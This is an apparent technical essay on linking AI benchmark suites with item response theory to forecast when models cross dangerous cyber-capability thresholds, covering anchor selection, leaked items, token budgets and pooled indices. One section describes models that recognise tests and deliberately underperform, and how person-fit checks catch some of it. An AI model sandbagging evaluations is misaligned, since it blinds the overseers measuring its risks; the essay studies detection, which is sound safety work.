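Weber, Becker and colleagues (2026) report a much larger gap in *The stability of IRT parameters under several test equating conditions*. They simulated answers from test takers and items with known properties, then checked how well each method recovered the true values after linking three tests. They ran 400 combinations of conditions 1,000 times each, with samples as small as 25 people. Averaged over all conditions, the root mean square error in ability was 23 units with mean-sigma, 3.1 with Stocking-Lord and 1.2 with Haebara.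 The simulated people had a standard deviation of about one unit, so an error of 23 makes the ability estimates useless. The average includes many conditions where accurate linking was unrealistic, but the curve-matching methods did much better in them.

Weber and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the choice of method matters relatively little. That is reasonable for ranking people, since the correlations between true and estimated abilities were 0.81 for mean-sigma, 0.87 for Stocking-Lord and 0.88 for Haebara. But a forecaster needs to know how far a model is from a threshold, and a method can preserve the ranking while getting the distances badly wrong.

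The methods can also disagree on real data. *Equalização das escalas NESSCA e SARA* (2020) links two clinical scales for Machado-Joseph disease, an inherited movement disorder. Its slopes are 0.98 with mean-mean, 1.16 with both mean-sigma and Stocking-Lord, and 1.24 with Haebara. If the slope in the five-anchor example varied that much while the anchors' average stayed fixed, the threshold would be between five and nine months away. Running several methods takes minutes, and a wide spread of answers suggests that the anchors don't determine the link well.

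Curve matching needs item discriminations, which are hard to estimate well from small samples. It also squares the gaps between curves, which gives an anchor that fits badly a lot of influence. Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks*, use a robust version of Haebara's method for the Duolingo English Test, an online language exam. It penalises large gaps roughly in proportion to their size instead of their square, and it gives more weight to anchors with more responses. Before running it, they fit a provisional mean-sigma link, drop the tenth of the anchors that fit worst, and repeat this up to five times.

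Robust methods work only if most of the anchors are sound. *Differential Item Functioning* (2026), a paper on items that behave differently for different groups, explains that responses alone can't separate a uniform change in the items from a change in the test-takers' ability. If every anchor had become 0.8 units easier, the newer models would look 0.8 units more able. Analysts therefore assume that only a few items have changed. Duolingo can discard a tenth of its anchors and still have plenty, but a suite with five anchors loses a fifth of its evidence by dropping one.

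### Fitting everything at once or freezing the old anchors

Concurrent calibration is the joint fit of both suites mentioned earlier, and it needs no separate A and B. It uses all the evidence and automatically gives more weight to anchors with more results. It is the natural choice when one organisation holds every result and is free to revise its earlier estimates. The fit must allow older and newer models to have different average abilities, as Jewsbury and colleagues did for different groups of candidates. Otherwise it will tend to pull the ability estimates for the two generations closer together.

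Concurrent calibration also requires every model's result on every item, which developers seldom publish. Separate calibrations are easier to combine because two organisations can exchange the anchor items' difficulties and discriminations without sharing transcripts or individual models' results. Linking separate calibrations may lose little accuracy. Jewsbury and colleagues calibrated four quarters of Duolingo data separately, linked them with the robust Haebara method, and compared the result with a single fit to the whole year. The two sets of item difficulties correlated at 0.998, and the log discriminations at 0.991. However, each quarter had tens of thousands of items and hundreds of thousands of test takers, so this shows how well the method can work with abundant data.

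Refitting all past results can exceed the available computer memory at Duolingo's size, but this isn't a concern for a suite with a few hundred tasks and a few dozen models. The more serious problem for a forecaster is that each new fit changes all the old estimates. A threshold published at 4.4 might move to 4.2, and the estimates for last year's models would change too, even though nobody had rerun them.

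Fixed-parameter calibration prevents this by keeping the anchors' difficulties and discriminations at their old values. The analyst runs models on both the anchors and the new tasks. Results on the anchors place the models on the old scale, and the same models' results on the new tasks then place those tasks on it. No published position changes, so this is the best method for tracking distance to a threshold across several successor suites.

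Freezing also makes old errors permanent. If an anchor's difficulty is wrongly estimated at 4.2 by chance, it stays at 4.2 in every later calibration. Jewsbury and colleagues also point out that reusing earlier item estimates, as freezing does, requires every item to have stayed the same, while a link fitted to all the anchors together only requires them to have stayed the same as a group.

Saturation also means that the frozen anchors can't precisely place new models that solve nearly all of them. With eight anchors and a = 1, if a model has a 50% chance of solving each, the standard error of its ability estimate from the anchors alone is 0.71. At 95%, the standard error is 1.6, and that uncertainty carries over to the new tasks. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) uses a frozen anchor set for language models and drops any item that no model in its reference panel solves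 between 20% and 80% of the time. When a model is outside the panel's range, the method generates new items near that model's limit and links them to the scale. Generating items is much easier for short prompts than for hacking tasks that take experts many hours.

### Growing Pains

*Growing Pains* (Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of frozen anchors on language models. New datasets keep appearing, and running every model on all of them is impractical. The paper's method adds datasets to a benchmark suite one at a time without rerunning the models already evaluated.

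They first calibrate one dataset on a group of reference models. They then cluster similar items and choose the most representative item from each cluster as an anchor. When a new dataset arrives, they estimate its item parameters while keeping those of all earlier anchors fixed, and then choose anchors from the new dataset. A new model has to answer only the anchors. From those answers they estimate its ability and predict its accuracy on the full datasets. They use a version of the two-parameter model that gives each AI model several abilities instead of one, so an AI model can be strong at mathematics and weak at law.

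The experiments used past results from 395 models on six datasets from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. They also used results from 428 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Habba and colleagues arranged the datasets in randomly ordered chains and added them one at a time. At each step, they compared the predicted accuracy on the dataset just added with the measured accuracy on all its questions.

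With 100 anchors per dataset, the average error was two to three percentage points and didn't grow as the chains got longer. This is encouraging, because errors could have built up with each link. Concurrent calibration was no more accurate and took more work with each added dataset, while the work of adding a dataset with frozen anchors stayed constant.

They also checked whether the anchors ranked the models correctly. A rank correlation of 1 means the predicted order exactly matches the order on the full datasets. The table includes a simple baseline, the average score on randomly chosen questions.

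| Collection | Questions per dataset | Random questions | Concurrent calibration | Frozen anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 25 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 100 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 200 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| MMLU | 10 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| MMLU | 25 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| MMLU | 50 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| MMLU | 100 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

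Freezing the anchors gives almost the same results as refitting everything. Anchors clearly outperform random questions when there are few questions, but the advantage is mostly gone by 200, and on MMLU it has already disappeared at 25. The 0.98 at the bottom of the table is less impressive than it looks, because 100 questions from each of 57 subjects would be about 40% of the exam, and some subjects have only 100 questions in total.

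The effect of an error of two or three points depends on the model's score. With a = 1, an error of 2.5 points corresponds to 0.1 units of ability for a model that scores 50%, or one month of progress at 1.2 units a year. For a model that scores 95%, the same error corresponds to about half a unit, or five months. The average error in percentage points can therefore look small even when the link is too imprecise to date a threshold crossing.

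Habba and colleagues conclude that accurate prediction takes at least dozens of reference models. On the Leaderboard datasets, results were unstable with 25 models and became reliable at roughly 100. On MMLU, 25 were enough, perhaps because its subjects resemble one another more than the Leaderboard's datasets do.

### Which tasks make good anchors

Habba and colleagues also tried using as anchors the items with the highest discrimination, which separate strong models from weak ones most sharply. The prediction error was substantially higher than with clustering. The most discriminating items were concentrated in a narrow region of difficulty and discrimination, while the clusters covered the whole range.

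Anchors need to cover a range of difficulties to link two scales, as the mean-sigma formula shows. If five anchors all have a difficulty of 2.0 on the old scale and −0.5 on the new one, the shift at that point is clear, but both standard deviations are zero, so the slope is undetermined. A highly discriminating item also covers a narrower range of the scale.

Discrimination still helps once the difficulties are well spread. In the simulation by Weber and colleagues, the anchors' difficulties were random and therefore already spread out, and tests with more discriminating anchors recovered the order of the test takers' abilities better. Weber and colleagues also cite earlier work in which anchors of middling difficulty improved the estimates, but a narrow set can't estimate the slope reliably for a much harder successor. It makes sense to divide the difficulty range into bands and then pick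 a discriminating task from each.

With few models, even that second step may be useless. When Weber and colleagues simulated only 25 test takers, the correlation between true and estimated discriminations was 0.20. A tester who used such a sample to pick the most discriminating tasks would mostly pick tasks whose estimates were high by chance. It would be better to spread the anchors across difficulty levels and task types, and to drop only tasks that are clearly broken or that almost every model solves or fails.

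A suite also needs enough anchors. Cook and Eignor recommend at least 20% of the test, or at least eight tasks in a 40-task suite. Weber and colleagues cite a 1988 comparison by Hills and colleagues in which five anchors gave unsatisfactory results and ten worked well. Winsteps' *Equating and linking tests*, a guide from a maker of Rasch software, accepts five if they are spread over the range of difficulty. It considers three just about possible, but one or two might malfunction. The five anchors in the worked example would be a bare minimum, and they give a clean answer only because their difficulties contain no error.

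### Few tasks and few models

Agent suites, in which a model works through long tasks with tools, have far less data than these methods normally use. Habba and colleagues took 100 anchors from each dataset, while Cybench has only 40 tasks. Habba and colleagues also ordered their datasets randomly and had results from the same large set of models for each one, so no step in a chain resembled the move from a saturated suite to one that older models can barely start. Their results support freezing anchors but don't show how accurate it would be with eight hacking tasks.

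The shortage of models is worse. In the simulation by Weber and colleagues, accuracy depended heavily on the number of test takers per test:

| Test takers | Correlation for discrimination | Correlation for difficulty | Correlation for ability | Root mean square error in ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 40 |
| 50 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 14.5 |
| 100 | 0.47 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 2.2 |
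| 500 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.59 |

Weber and colleagues call samples of 25 and 50 unacceptable, and an AI tester is likely to have samples of that size. The study's averages somewhat overstate the error for a well-planned agent suite, because they include tests with a single anchor and multiple-choice tests on which people could guess. Without guessing, the average error in ability was 2.8 units, compared with 16 when guessers had a one-in-four chance of being right. A model can't realistically guess the hidden string in a hacking task, so agent suites avoid one of the largest sources of error in the study.

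A simple calculation gives a more favourable estimate for a single task. If 20 models of known ability attempt it once each, and each has about a 28% or 72% chance of solving it, its estimated difficulty has a standard error of 0.5 when a = 1. Neighbouring anchors in the worked example are 0.6 units apart on the old scale, so even under these good conditions the estimates could easily put two neighbours in the wrong order. The resulting link error would carry over into the forecast date.

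One response is to estimate fewer parameters. For a 40-task suite, the two-parameter model has 80 item parameters and the Rasch model has 40. A shift-only link estimates one number instead of two, so random error affects it less, but it will be wrong if the units differ. With only five or eight anchors, a forecaster could reasonably calculate both links and publish both forecasts, here six and nine months, unless the discriminations give a clear reason to prefer one.

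Results from 30 AI models on a hacking suite are enough to estimate at most one ability per model. Li and colleagues checked tinyBenchmarks, an earlier project that shortened popular benchmarks to about 100 questions each, and found that its statistical model fitted the data very badly on all five benchmarks they tested. They attribute the poor fit to estimating up to 15 abilities from only 395 AI models. With only one ability, the calibration can't separate an increase in the successor's share of cryptography tasks from a change in difficulty, so the tester has to keep the mix of tasks similar to the old suite's.

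Repeated attempts provide some extra information. *Item Response Scaling Laws* proposes Beta-IRT, which uses the share of attempts that succeed instead of a single pass or fail. One of its tests had only 12 language models and 120 questions, with up to 2,500 attempts per question. Making ten independent attempts instead of one reduces the random error in a model's success rate on a task by a factor of about three. But repeated attempts don't add new models, so they can't show whether a task that is hard for the models tested would also be hard for others. Long agent tasks are also expensive to repeat.

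Even a large calibration may transfer imperfectly to later models. Li and colleagues calibrated ARC, a set of school science questions, on 2,998 models released before May 2024 and then tested 322 later ones. At their strictest precision setting, the average error in ability was 0.126, compared with 0.084 when they divided the models at random. A 50% increase is tolerable when the error is that small to begin with. But a dangerous capability suite has perhaps a hundredth as many models to calibrate on, and a forecaster most needs to place the newest models.

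## When shared items and repeated runs stop being comparable

A link between the suites works only if the anchor items keep their difficulty or the models run on both suites keep their ability. Either can change even when the task text and model weights stay the same. Educational testers call a change in an item's difficulty or discrimination over time "drift", and drift in a single anchor can badly distort a forecast.

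### One leaked anchor

In the five-anchor example, a model at 1.0 on the successor's scale converted to 3.8 on the old one, six months short of the threshold at 4.4. Suppose someone posts a solution to the hardest anchor before developers train the newer models. Those models solve it more often, and the new calibration puts its difficulty at −0.5 instead of 0.5. The new difficulties now average −0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.510, so:

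A = 0.849 / 0.510 = 1.66

B = 2.0 − 1.66 × (−0.7) = 3.16

The model's score converts to 4.83 (using unrounded A and B), so the model appears to have crossed the threshold already. The leak has added about ten months of false progress.

The error is so large because the leak squeezed the new difficulties together. In the mean-sigma formula, a narrower spread implies a bigger unit on the new scale, so the slope rises. The model lies above all the anchors, where a steeper slope raises its converted score most. A leak of the easiest anchor would widen the spread and lower the slope. If that anchor's difficulty fell from −1.5 to −2.5, the slope A would be 0.82 and the model's score would convert to 3.40, ten months short of the threshold. The shift-only link is much less sensitive. Either leak raises its result from 3.5 to 3.7 and shortens the forecast time to the threshold from nine months to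 seven.

Exposure is an old problem in school testing. Stedman (2009), in *The NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessment*, notes that in the 1970s scores were higher on questions that the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a survey of American pupils, had released to the public. A question can also become easier without a leak. Kolen, in *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP*, cites a science question about acid rain that became easier over four uses between 1978 and 1988, presumably because acid rain was in the news rather than because pupils knew more science. A hacking task can likewise become easier if researchers publish a guide to the technique it requires and later models train on the guide.

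Training on similar tasks is harder to detect than a leaked solution. If a developer trains a model on thousands of new puzzles of the same kind as the anchors, all the anchors become easier together and still give consistent results. The model's gain on that kind of puzzle is real, but in the link it counts as a gain in general hacking ability.

### METR's public and private tasks

In March 2026, METR checked its own suite for signs of exposure. About 15% of its 228 tasks are public, including all five from RE-Bench, a collection of AI research tasks. METR recalculated each model's 50% time horizon using only the private tasks. Most results changed by no more than 5–10%, some up and some down. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. If time horizons double every four months, that difference equals about three months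 of progress.

Nearly all of the drop came from RE-Bench. Claude Opus 4.5 had left room for improvement on four RE-Bench tasks, with success rates of 0%, 25%, 25% and 50%. Opus 4.6 scored 100%, 100%, 86% and 100% on the same four.

METR gave three reasons for not treating this as simple contamination. Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks. Simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised information about RE-Bench. And RE-Bench tasks are about optimisation, and Opus 4.6 also does particularly well on other optimisation tasks. METR suspects the result mainly shows how much a few tasks can change a time horizon.

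That reading is reasonable, but the comparison can't confirm it. Every RE-Bench task is public, so removing the public tasks removes all of RE-Bench, and nobody can tell whether exposure or the type of task made the difference. A few private optimisation tasks would help to separate the two. The memorisation checks also don't rule out training on similar tasks. METR accepts that using only private tasks would have been reasonable, so a forecaster has two defensible figures for the same model.

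### Repairs, rescoring and new software

A repaired anchor is effectively a new item. If only the grader was wrong, the tester can regrade saved transcripts from the older models and keep the anchor. If a missing file made the task impossible, the older models' failures are not evidence of its difficulty, and the tester has to rerun those models or stop using the task as an anchor.

Correcting a model's failures can lower its estimated time horizon. When METR altered Opus 4.6's data so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. A few surprising failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallow. Without them, the curve was steeper and dropped below 50% success at a shorter task length.

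Forecasters have to apply changes in the analysis to old results as well as new ones. When METR fixed an error in its fitting method in March 2026, its time horizon estimates for recent models fell by up to 20%, while those for earlier models changed less. A forecaster who combined corrected results for new models with uncorrected results for old ones would have seen an apparent slowdown caused by the fix.

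New tools and agent software rarely affect all tasks equally. Condensing earlier context, which helped GPT-5.5 on long hacking exercises, does little for a puzzle that a model can finish in a few steps. If the long anchors become easier and the short ones don't, the anchors' difficulties move closer together and A rises, much as it did when the hardest anchor leaked.

### The 1986 reading anomaly

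Unchanged questions can produce a false trend even if they haven't leaked. In 1986, NAEP recorded a steep fall in reading scores since 1984 among 9- and 17-year-olds. The fall among 17-year-olds was equivalent to about two years of growth. Yet *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) reports that 13-year-olds had improved slightly.

Rothman's *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (1988) describes the early search for the cause of a drop in NAEP reading scores. Scores in other subjects looked normal, and neither test publishers nor state officials had seen a similar fall in reading. NAEP's staff considered statistical procedures, sampling, the types of question, and the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger on a testing day. None of these explained the results. Beaton and colleagues ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. They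 could not rule out an effect from changes in how NAEP had run the test, or estimate its size from the existing data.

An outside panel blamed those changes. Rothman (1988) reported in *NAEP’s ‘Anomaly’ Blamed on Changes In Test’s Design* that NAEP had tested pupils 22 days earlier in 1986 than in 1984 and had asked them more background questions. The gap between strong and weak readers had also widened, and the panel suggested that the changes had hurt weaker pupils most. It thought the 1984 scores might also have been unusually high, which would have exaggerated the fall.

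To settle the matter, NAEP gave both the 1984 and the 1986 versions to samples of pupils in 1988, so any difference in results between the versions had to come from the tests. Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990) published the full investigation as *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*. According to Rothman's *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (1990), they found that reading had declined only slightly between 1984 and 1986 and had returned to its 1984 level by 1988. The large fall probably arose because NAEP had put the 1984 questions in a different context in 1986.

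Comparing whole versions measures the combined effect of all the changes, but not how much each one contributed. Zwick and colleagues acknowledged that the results "are not fully understood", and NAEP again left the 1986 scores out of its trend report. The researchers advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure". They also recommended using new items for long-range trends only after they had appeared in two consecutive assessments.

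NAEP then split into an assessment that could change with the curriculum and a trend assessment that kept the same booklets and procedures. NAEP's *Context Effects*, a page of its technical documentation, explains that items always appear together in fixed blocks because their estimated difficulties may not hold in other surroundings. For the same reason, NAEP prefers to link tests through equivalent random samples of pupils rather than shared items. For an AI agent, the surroundings include the prompt, the tools, the time limit and the token budget.

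### Larger token budgets

Testers limit how many tokens an agent can use on each attempt. Until recently the exact limit mattered little, because models soon got stuck and extra tokens didn't help. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that this began to change for frontier models in November 2025. AISI and the security company Irregular each tested older and newer models on their own private hacking tasks. They used much larger budgets than usual, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular.

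In AISI's tests, the success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. For about 8% of tasks, models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones did. AISI couldn't say exactly how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the agent software, which condensed earlier work so that models could keep going. Its samples were also too small to estimate success rates precisely.

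AISI suggests, as an illustration, that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. If the tasks are equally difficult and a = 1, that increase is equivalent to a gain of 2.1 units of ability, or 21 months of progress at 1.2 units a year. A tester who raised the token budget while switching to the harder suite could easily mistake the effect of the larger budget for an improvement in the model.

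Newer models benefit more from the larger budget, so a constant correction measured on an old model would be too small for a new one. It is safer to run the anchors at the old budget when estimating the link, then run the successor's tasks at both budgets. The low-budget results continue the trend, and the high-budget results show what the model can do. Using only a fixed cap, such as the 2.5 million tokens per task on AISI's narrow suite, would increasingly understate what the newest models can do. The extra runs are affordable, since AISI's 50-million-token runs cost about $10 each on average. The problem may be smaller outside hacking, because AISI notes that some software engineering tasks may not show the same gains.

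### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises it is being tested may become more cautious or deliberately underperform (sandbagging). Suppose that newer models recognise the five anchors as test tasks and hold back on them, but work normally on the rest of the successor. If this makes every anchor look 0.5 units harder, the model in the example converts to 3.2 instead of 3.8, and the threshold appears a year away instead of six months.

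Person-fit statistics look for this kind of inconsistency. They measure how surprising a model's pattern of successes and failures is, given its overall ability. The most common one is l_z:

l_z = (log-likelihood of the results − expected log-likelihood) / standard deviation

A strongly negative value means the pattern is improbable, for example because the model failed easy tasks and solved hard ones. The table applies the formula to three models that each solved three of the five anchors. It uses the old difficulties and a discrimination of 1, so all three models have the same estimated ability.

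| Anchors solved (1 is the easiest) | Estimated ability | l_z |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| 1, 2 and 5 | 2.5 | −0.2 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 2.5 | −3.0 |

The last pattern stands out. The middle one, which a leak of anchor 5 might produce, looks ordinary. With so few tasks, person-fit statistics can detect a model that behaves very strangely but will probably miss a single leaked anchor.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested the person-fit statistic l_z on 196 items from HarmBench, which measures whether models refuse harmful requests. They instructed models to be as cautious as possible because they were being evaluated. In some runs the instruction applied to every item, and in others only to one category of harm or to items with a trigger phrase. With a cutoff that wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary models, l_z caught 90% of the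 single-category runs and 97% of the trigger runs. It caught only 35% of the runs in which the model was cautious on every item, because a uniform change looks like a different level of ability.

A second check, for uniform changes, compared a new ability estimate from 40 items with the same model's earlier estimate. It flagged 84% of the uniform runs, and the two checks together caught 94–97% of runs of every kind. But these models were following a prompt, and a model trained to evade detection could be harder to catch. The second check also needs an earlier, honest result from the same model, which a newly released model doesn't have. If a new model underperforms evenly on every task in a dangerous capability suite, its results will look like those of a weaker model.

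### A successor that tests a different skill

The anchors can be stable while the rest of the successor measures something else. NAEP, which has a fixed assessment and a changing one, shows how this affects trends. Kolen reports that high school writing showed greater relative gains on the changing assessment than on the fixed one. In science at about age 13, the median boy's lead over the median girl, relative to the spread of scores, was two and a half times as large on the fixed assessment as on the changing one. Kolen suggests that the fixed assessment's heavier use of multiple-choice questions may be part of the reason. No single conversion between the two science tests could be right for both boys and girls.

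The AI equivalent is a successor that replaces short puzzles with whole attacks, or adds the discovery of unknown flaws, which existing cyber suites barely measure. Some developers may have trained their models for long tasks while others have not. Evaluators can check for this problem by estimating each new model's ability separately from the anchors and from the new tasks. For example, the anchors might put two models at 1.0, while the new tasks put one at 1.6 and the other at 0.4. If the gap is larger than the standard errors can explain, the suites are measuring different abilities.

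### Finding the anchor that moved

A test for differential item functioning checks whether equally able models from different generations solve an item equally often. For example, if an older and a newer model are both at 2.2 on the old scale, based on their results on other tasks, each should have a 27% chance of solving the hardest anchor, which is at 3.2. After the leak, the anchor's effective difficulty for newer models is 2.0, so the newer model has a 55% chance.

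With few models, the tester can compare the anchor's old difficulty with its converted new difficulty and divide the gap by its standard error. Here the gap is 1.2 units. If each calibration used 20 models and estimated the difficulty with a standard error of 0.5, then:

standard error of the gap = √(0.5² + (1.2 × 0.5)²) = 0.78

The gap is only 1.5 standard errors, so a conventional test at the 5% level would detect this leak about one time in three, even if the link were otherwise exact. With 80 models in each calibration, it would detect the leak almost nine times in ten. Finding no significant gap in a small sample is therefore weak evidence that the anchors are sound.

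Another approach is to leave out one anchor at a time and recalculate the link. The table shows the results for the five anchors after the leak. The last column gives the largest remaining gap between an anchor's old difficulty and its converted new one.

| Anchor left out | A | Model converts to | Largest remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.66 | 4.83 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 1.90 | 5.15 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1.63 | 4.80 | 0.85 |
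| 3 | 1.70 | 4.97 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 2.14 | 5.86 | 0.65 |
| 5 (leaked) | 1.20 | 3.80 | 0.00 |

Anchor 5 can be identified as the leaked one because the other four anchors agree once it is removed. The size of the change doesn't identify it, since removing anchor 4, which is sound, raises the result by about as much as removing anchor 5 lowers it. Real estimates contain errors, so the agreement would never be this exact, and two leaked anchors could mask each other. Still, the table shows that the forecast depends on one task.

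Related anchors are best left out together, because a single published write-up may reveal the solutions to several tasks from the same competition. When METR compared ways to fit its success curves, it similarly left out each family of similar tasks in turn and predicted a model's results on that family from the remaining tasks.

### Rerunning an old model

NAEP had to use two samples of pupils in 1988. An AI tester can avoid this by giving the old and new versions of a test to the same frozen model. Any change in the model's success rate on the old tasks after an update to the tools, grader or budget is then due to either the update or random variation.

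That variation is large in a single run. On 40 tasks that a model solves half the time, each ability estimate has a standard error of 0.32, so the difference between two runs has a standard error of 0.45. A shift would have to reach about 0.9 units, or nine months of progress, to stand out from this variation. Ten independent attempts per task reduce that threshold to about 0.3 units. Repetition works well here because the model and tasks stay the same and only the conditions change.

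The tester also has to know that repeated runs use the same model, because a company can change the version behind a name without telling anyone. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared responses on 500 chosen items with earlier responses and correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models.

Rerunning old models is a good way to check for changed test conditions, but it can't reveal that a task's solution has leaked. A frozen model that finished training before the leak has never seen the solution, so its results won't change unless it can search the web during the test. Old models also gain less from large token budgets, so testers need at least one recent model in the control group.

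### When a misfit is real progress

Dropping every anchor that misfits can hide a real change in ability. Suppose the hardest anchor had not leaked and the newer models had instead mastered the technique it needs. The difficulties would be the same as in the leak example, and the same checks would flag the same task. Leaving it out would put the model at 3.8 and delay the apparent threshold crossing. The hardest tasks are often closest to the dangerous capability, so automatic removal could discard the most important evidence.

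The NAEP panel had a similar disagreement. One member, Jeanne Chall, argued that the fall in reading was real and reflected changes in teaching, such as a shift away from phonics. The panel's chairman, Edward Haertel, replied that curricula don't change that fast. But Rothman reported that Haertel also worried the assessment was "not doing us much good" if people responded to surprising results by looking for other explanations. The 1988 comparison found that only a small part of the apparent decline was real.

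Haertel's argument from speed is much weaker for AI. By the earlier rough estimates, Claude models gained 2.2 units on Cybench in about four months, so a tester can't dismiss a jump just because it is large. The evidence against an anchor should include something besides the misfit, such as a published solution, a record of a repair, or a transcript in which the model gives an answer it never worked out.

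Without such evidence, the tester can write several new private tasks that need the same technique. If newer models solve these as often as the suspect anchor, the improvement is probably real. If they do much worse, the anchor has probably leaked. Opus 4.6's strong results on other optimisation tasks are evidence of this kind and support METR's decision to keep the RE-Bench tasks. Until the new tasks are ready, a forecaster in the five-anchor example should publish both results: the threshold is six months away if the suspect anchor is excluded, and already crossed if it is included.

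## Linking many cyber suites at once in a pooled index

A forecaster who follows hacking ability usually has a dozen or more suites from different organisations, rather than just one old suite and its planned successor. These suites share no tasks, and a different group of models was tested on each. A pooled index fits them all to a single ability scale, using models tested on several suites to link them.

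Suppose that suites A, B and C share no tasks and all have a discrimination of 1. An older model scores 73% on A, which puts it one unit above A's difficulty, and 12% on B, which puts it two units below B's. B is therefore three units harder than A. A newer model that has not taken A scores 50% on B, level with B's difficulty, and 27% on C, one unit below C's. C is therefore one unit harder than B and four units harder than A, although no model has taken both A and C. The newer model is three units above A's difficulty, so it would probably score about 95% on A.

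Every step in such a chain adds error, and a second route between the same suites helps to expose it. If a third model scored 82% on A and 5% on C, C would come out about 4.5 units harder than A instead of four. A pooled fit gives a value in between. A large disagreement between the routes suggests that the models ran under different conditions or that the suites measure different abilities.

### Fitting whole suites instead of items

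The Epoch Capabilities Index pools general AI benchmarks in this way. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Capability here means ability. The formula is the same item response model, with whole suites in place of single items. A suite's difficulty is the ability at which a model scores 50% on it. The slope replaces discrimination and mainly reflects how varied the tasks are. A suite that runs from very easy to very hard tasks has a low slope, because a model has to improve a lot to get through it.

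The fit needs only one percentage per model and suite, which developers often publish, whereas concurrent calibration needs every model's result on every item. But an analyst can no longer spot a leaked or broken task, because each percentage is an average over all the tasks in a suite.

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They had 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores, about a fifth. They left out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks, since it would do little to connect the rest. Epoch AI produced some of the scores itself, under consistent conditions. Others came from outside sources, which often used different agent software for different models.

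The computer starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them to minimise the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on large values (regularisation). The zero and unit are arbitrary here too, so Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old benchmark of everyday reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1.

Regularisation can hide a missing link between suites. If one group of suites shares no models with the others, infinitely many alignments of the two groups fit the scores equally well. The penalty selects the alignment with the smallest parameter values, and the output looks normal. An analyst should therefore check that every suite connects to the rest through several models with mid-range scores.

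Ho and colleagues measured progress using only models that set a new record when they were released. Capability among these models rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the difference between GPT-4.5, at 2.09, and GPT-5, at 2.65. The capability estimates did not use release dates, so the fitting method did not impose the nearly linear trend over time.

### Why the newest suites look too hard

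Ho and colleagues warn that their index probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Few models do well on a new benchmark, so most of its scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve, where a large change in difficulty hardly affects the predicted score. With a slope of 1, a model whose capability is four units below a suite's difficulty should score 1.8%, and one six units below should score 0.2%. Changing the agent software could easily shift a score by more than the difference between these two.

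This matters most to a forecaster when a model first does well on a new suite. Suppose the new suite is three units harder than the old one but the index puts it at four. The first model to score 50% on it then appears at 4 instead of 3. Its score on the old suite does little to correct this error, because a model at 3 should score 95% there and a model at 4 should score 98%. Later models that get middling scores on the new suite and do well on other suites should lower the estimate of the new suite's difficulty. The first model's estimated ability will then fall too, long after people have reacted to the jump.

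### Epoch AI's Cyber-ECI

In June 2026, Epoch AI used a modified version of the method to compare Claude Mythos Preview with earlier models at hacking. It pooled about fifteen suites and called the result the Cyber-ECI. The table shows some of the suites.

| Suite | What the model has to do | How Epoch AI entered the scores |
|---|---|---|
| AISI hacking puzzles | Break into a target system and find a hidden string | Four levels of difficulty as four separate suites |
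| AISI cyber ranges | Attack a simulated network in many steps | Average share of steps completed |
| Cybench | Solve 40 competition puzzles | Success rate per attempt |
| OpenAI contest puzzles | Solve professional-level puzzles | Original and reworked sets as two suites |
| CyberGym | Reproduce 1,507 known flaws | Rescaled so that 95% counts as full marks |
| SCONE-Bench | Find and exploit flaws in 405 smart contracts | Share exploited within eight attempts |
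| ExploitBench | Exploit 41 flaws in V8, a JavaScript engine | Average share of 16 stages reached |
| ExploitGym | Exploit 898 flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and other programs | Rescaled so that 65% counts as full marks |

Some suites allow one attempt at each task and others allow eight or more. This matters less than it would on a chart of percentages, because each suite has its own difficulty and slope in the fit. Allowing eight attempts just makes a suite easier, provided every model on that suite had the same number of attempts.

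For the same reason, Epoch AI treats a changed setup as a different suite or a different model. It links OpenAI's reworked puzzles to the originals through other suites, rather than assuming that the two sets are equally hard. It also lists two versions of Mythos Preview separately, an early internal one and the stronger one that Anthropic gave to selected partners in April.

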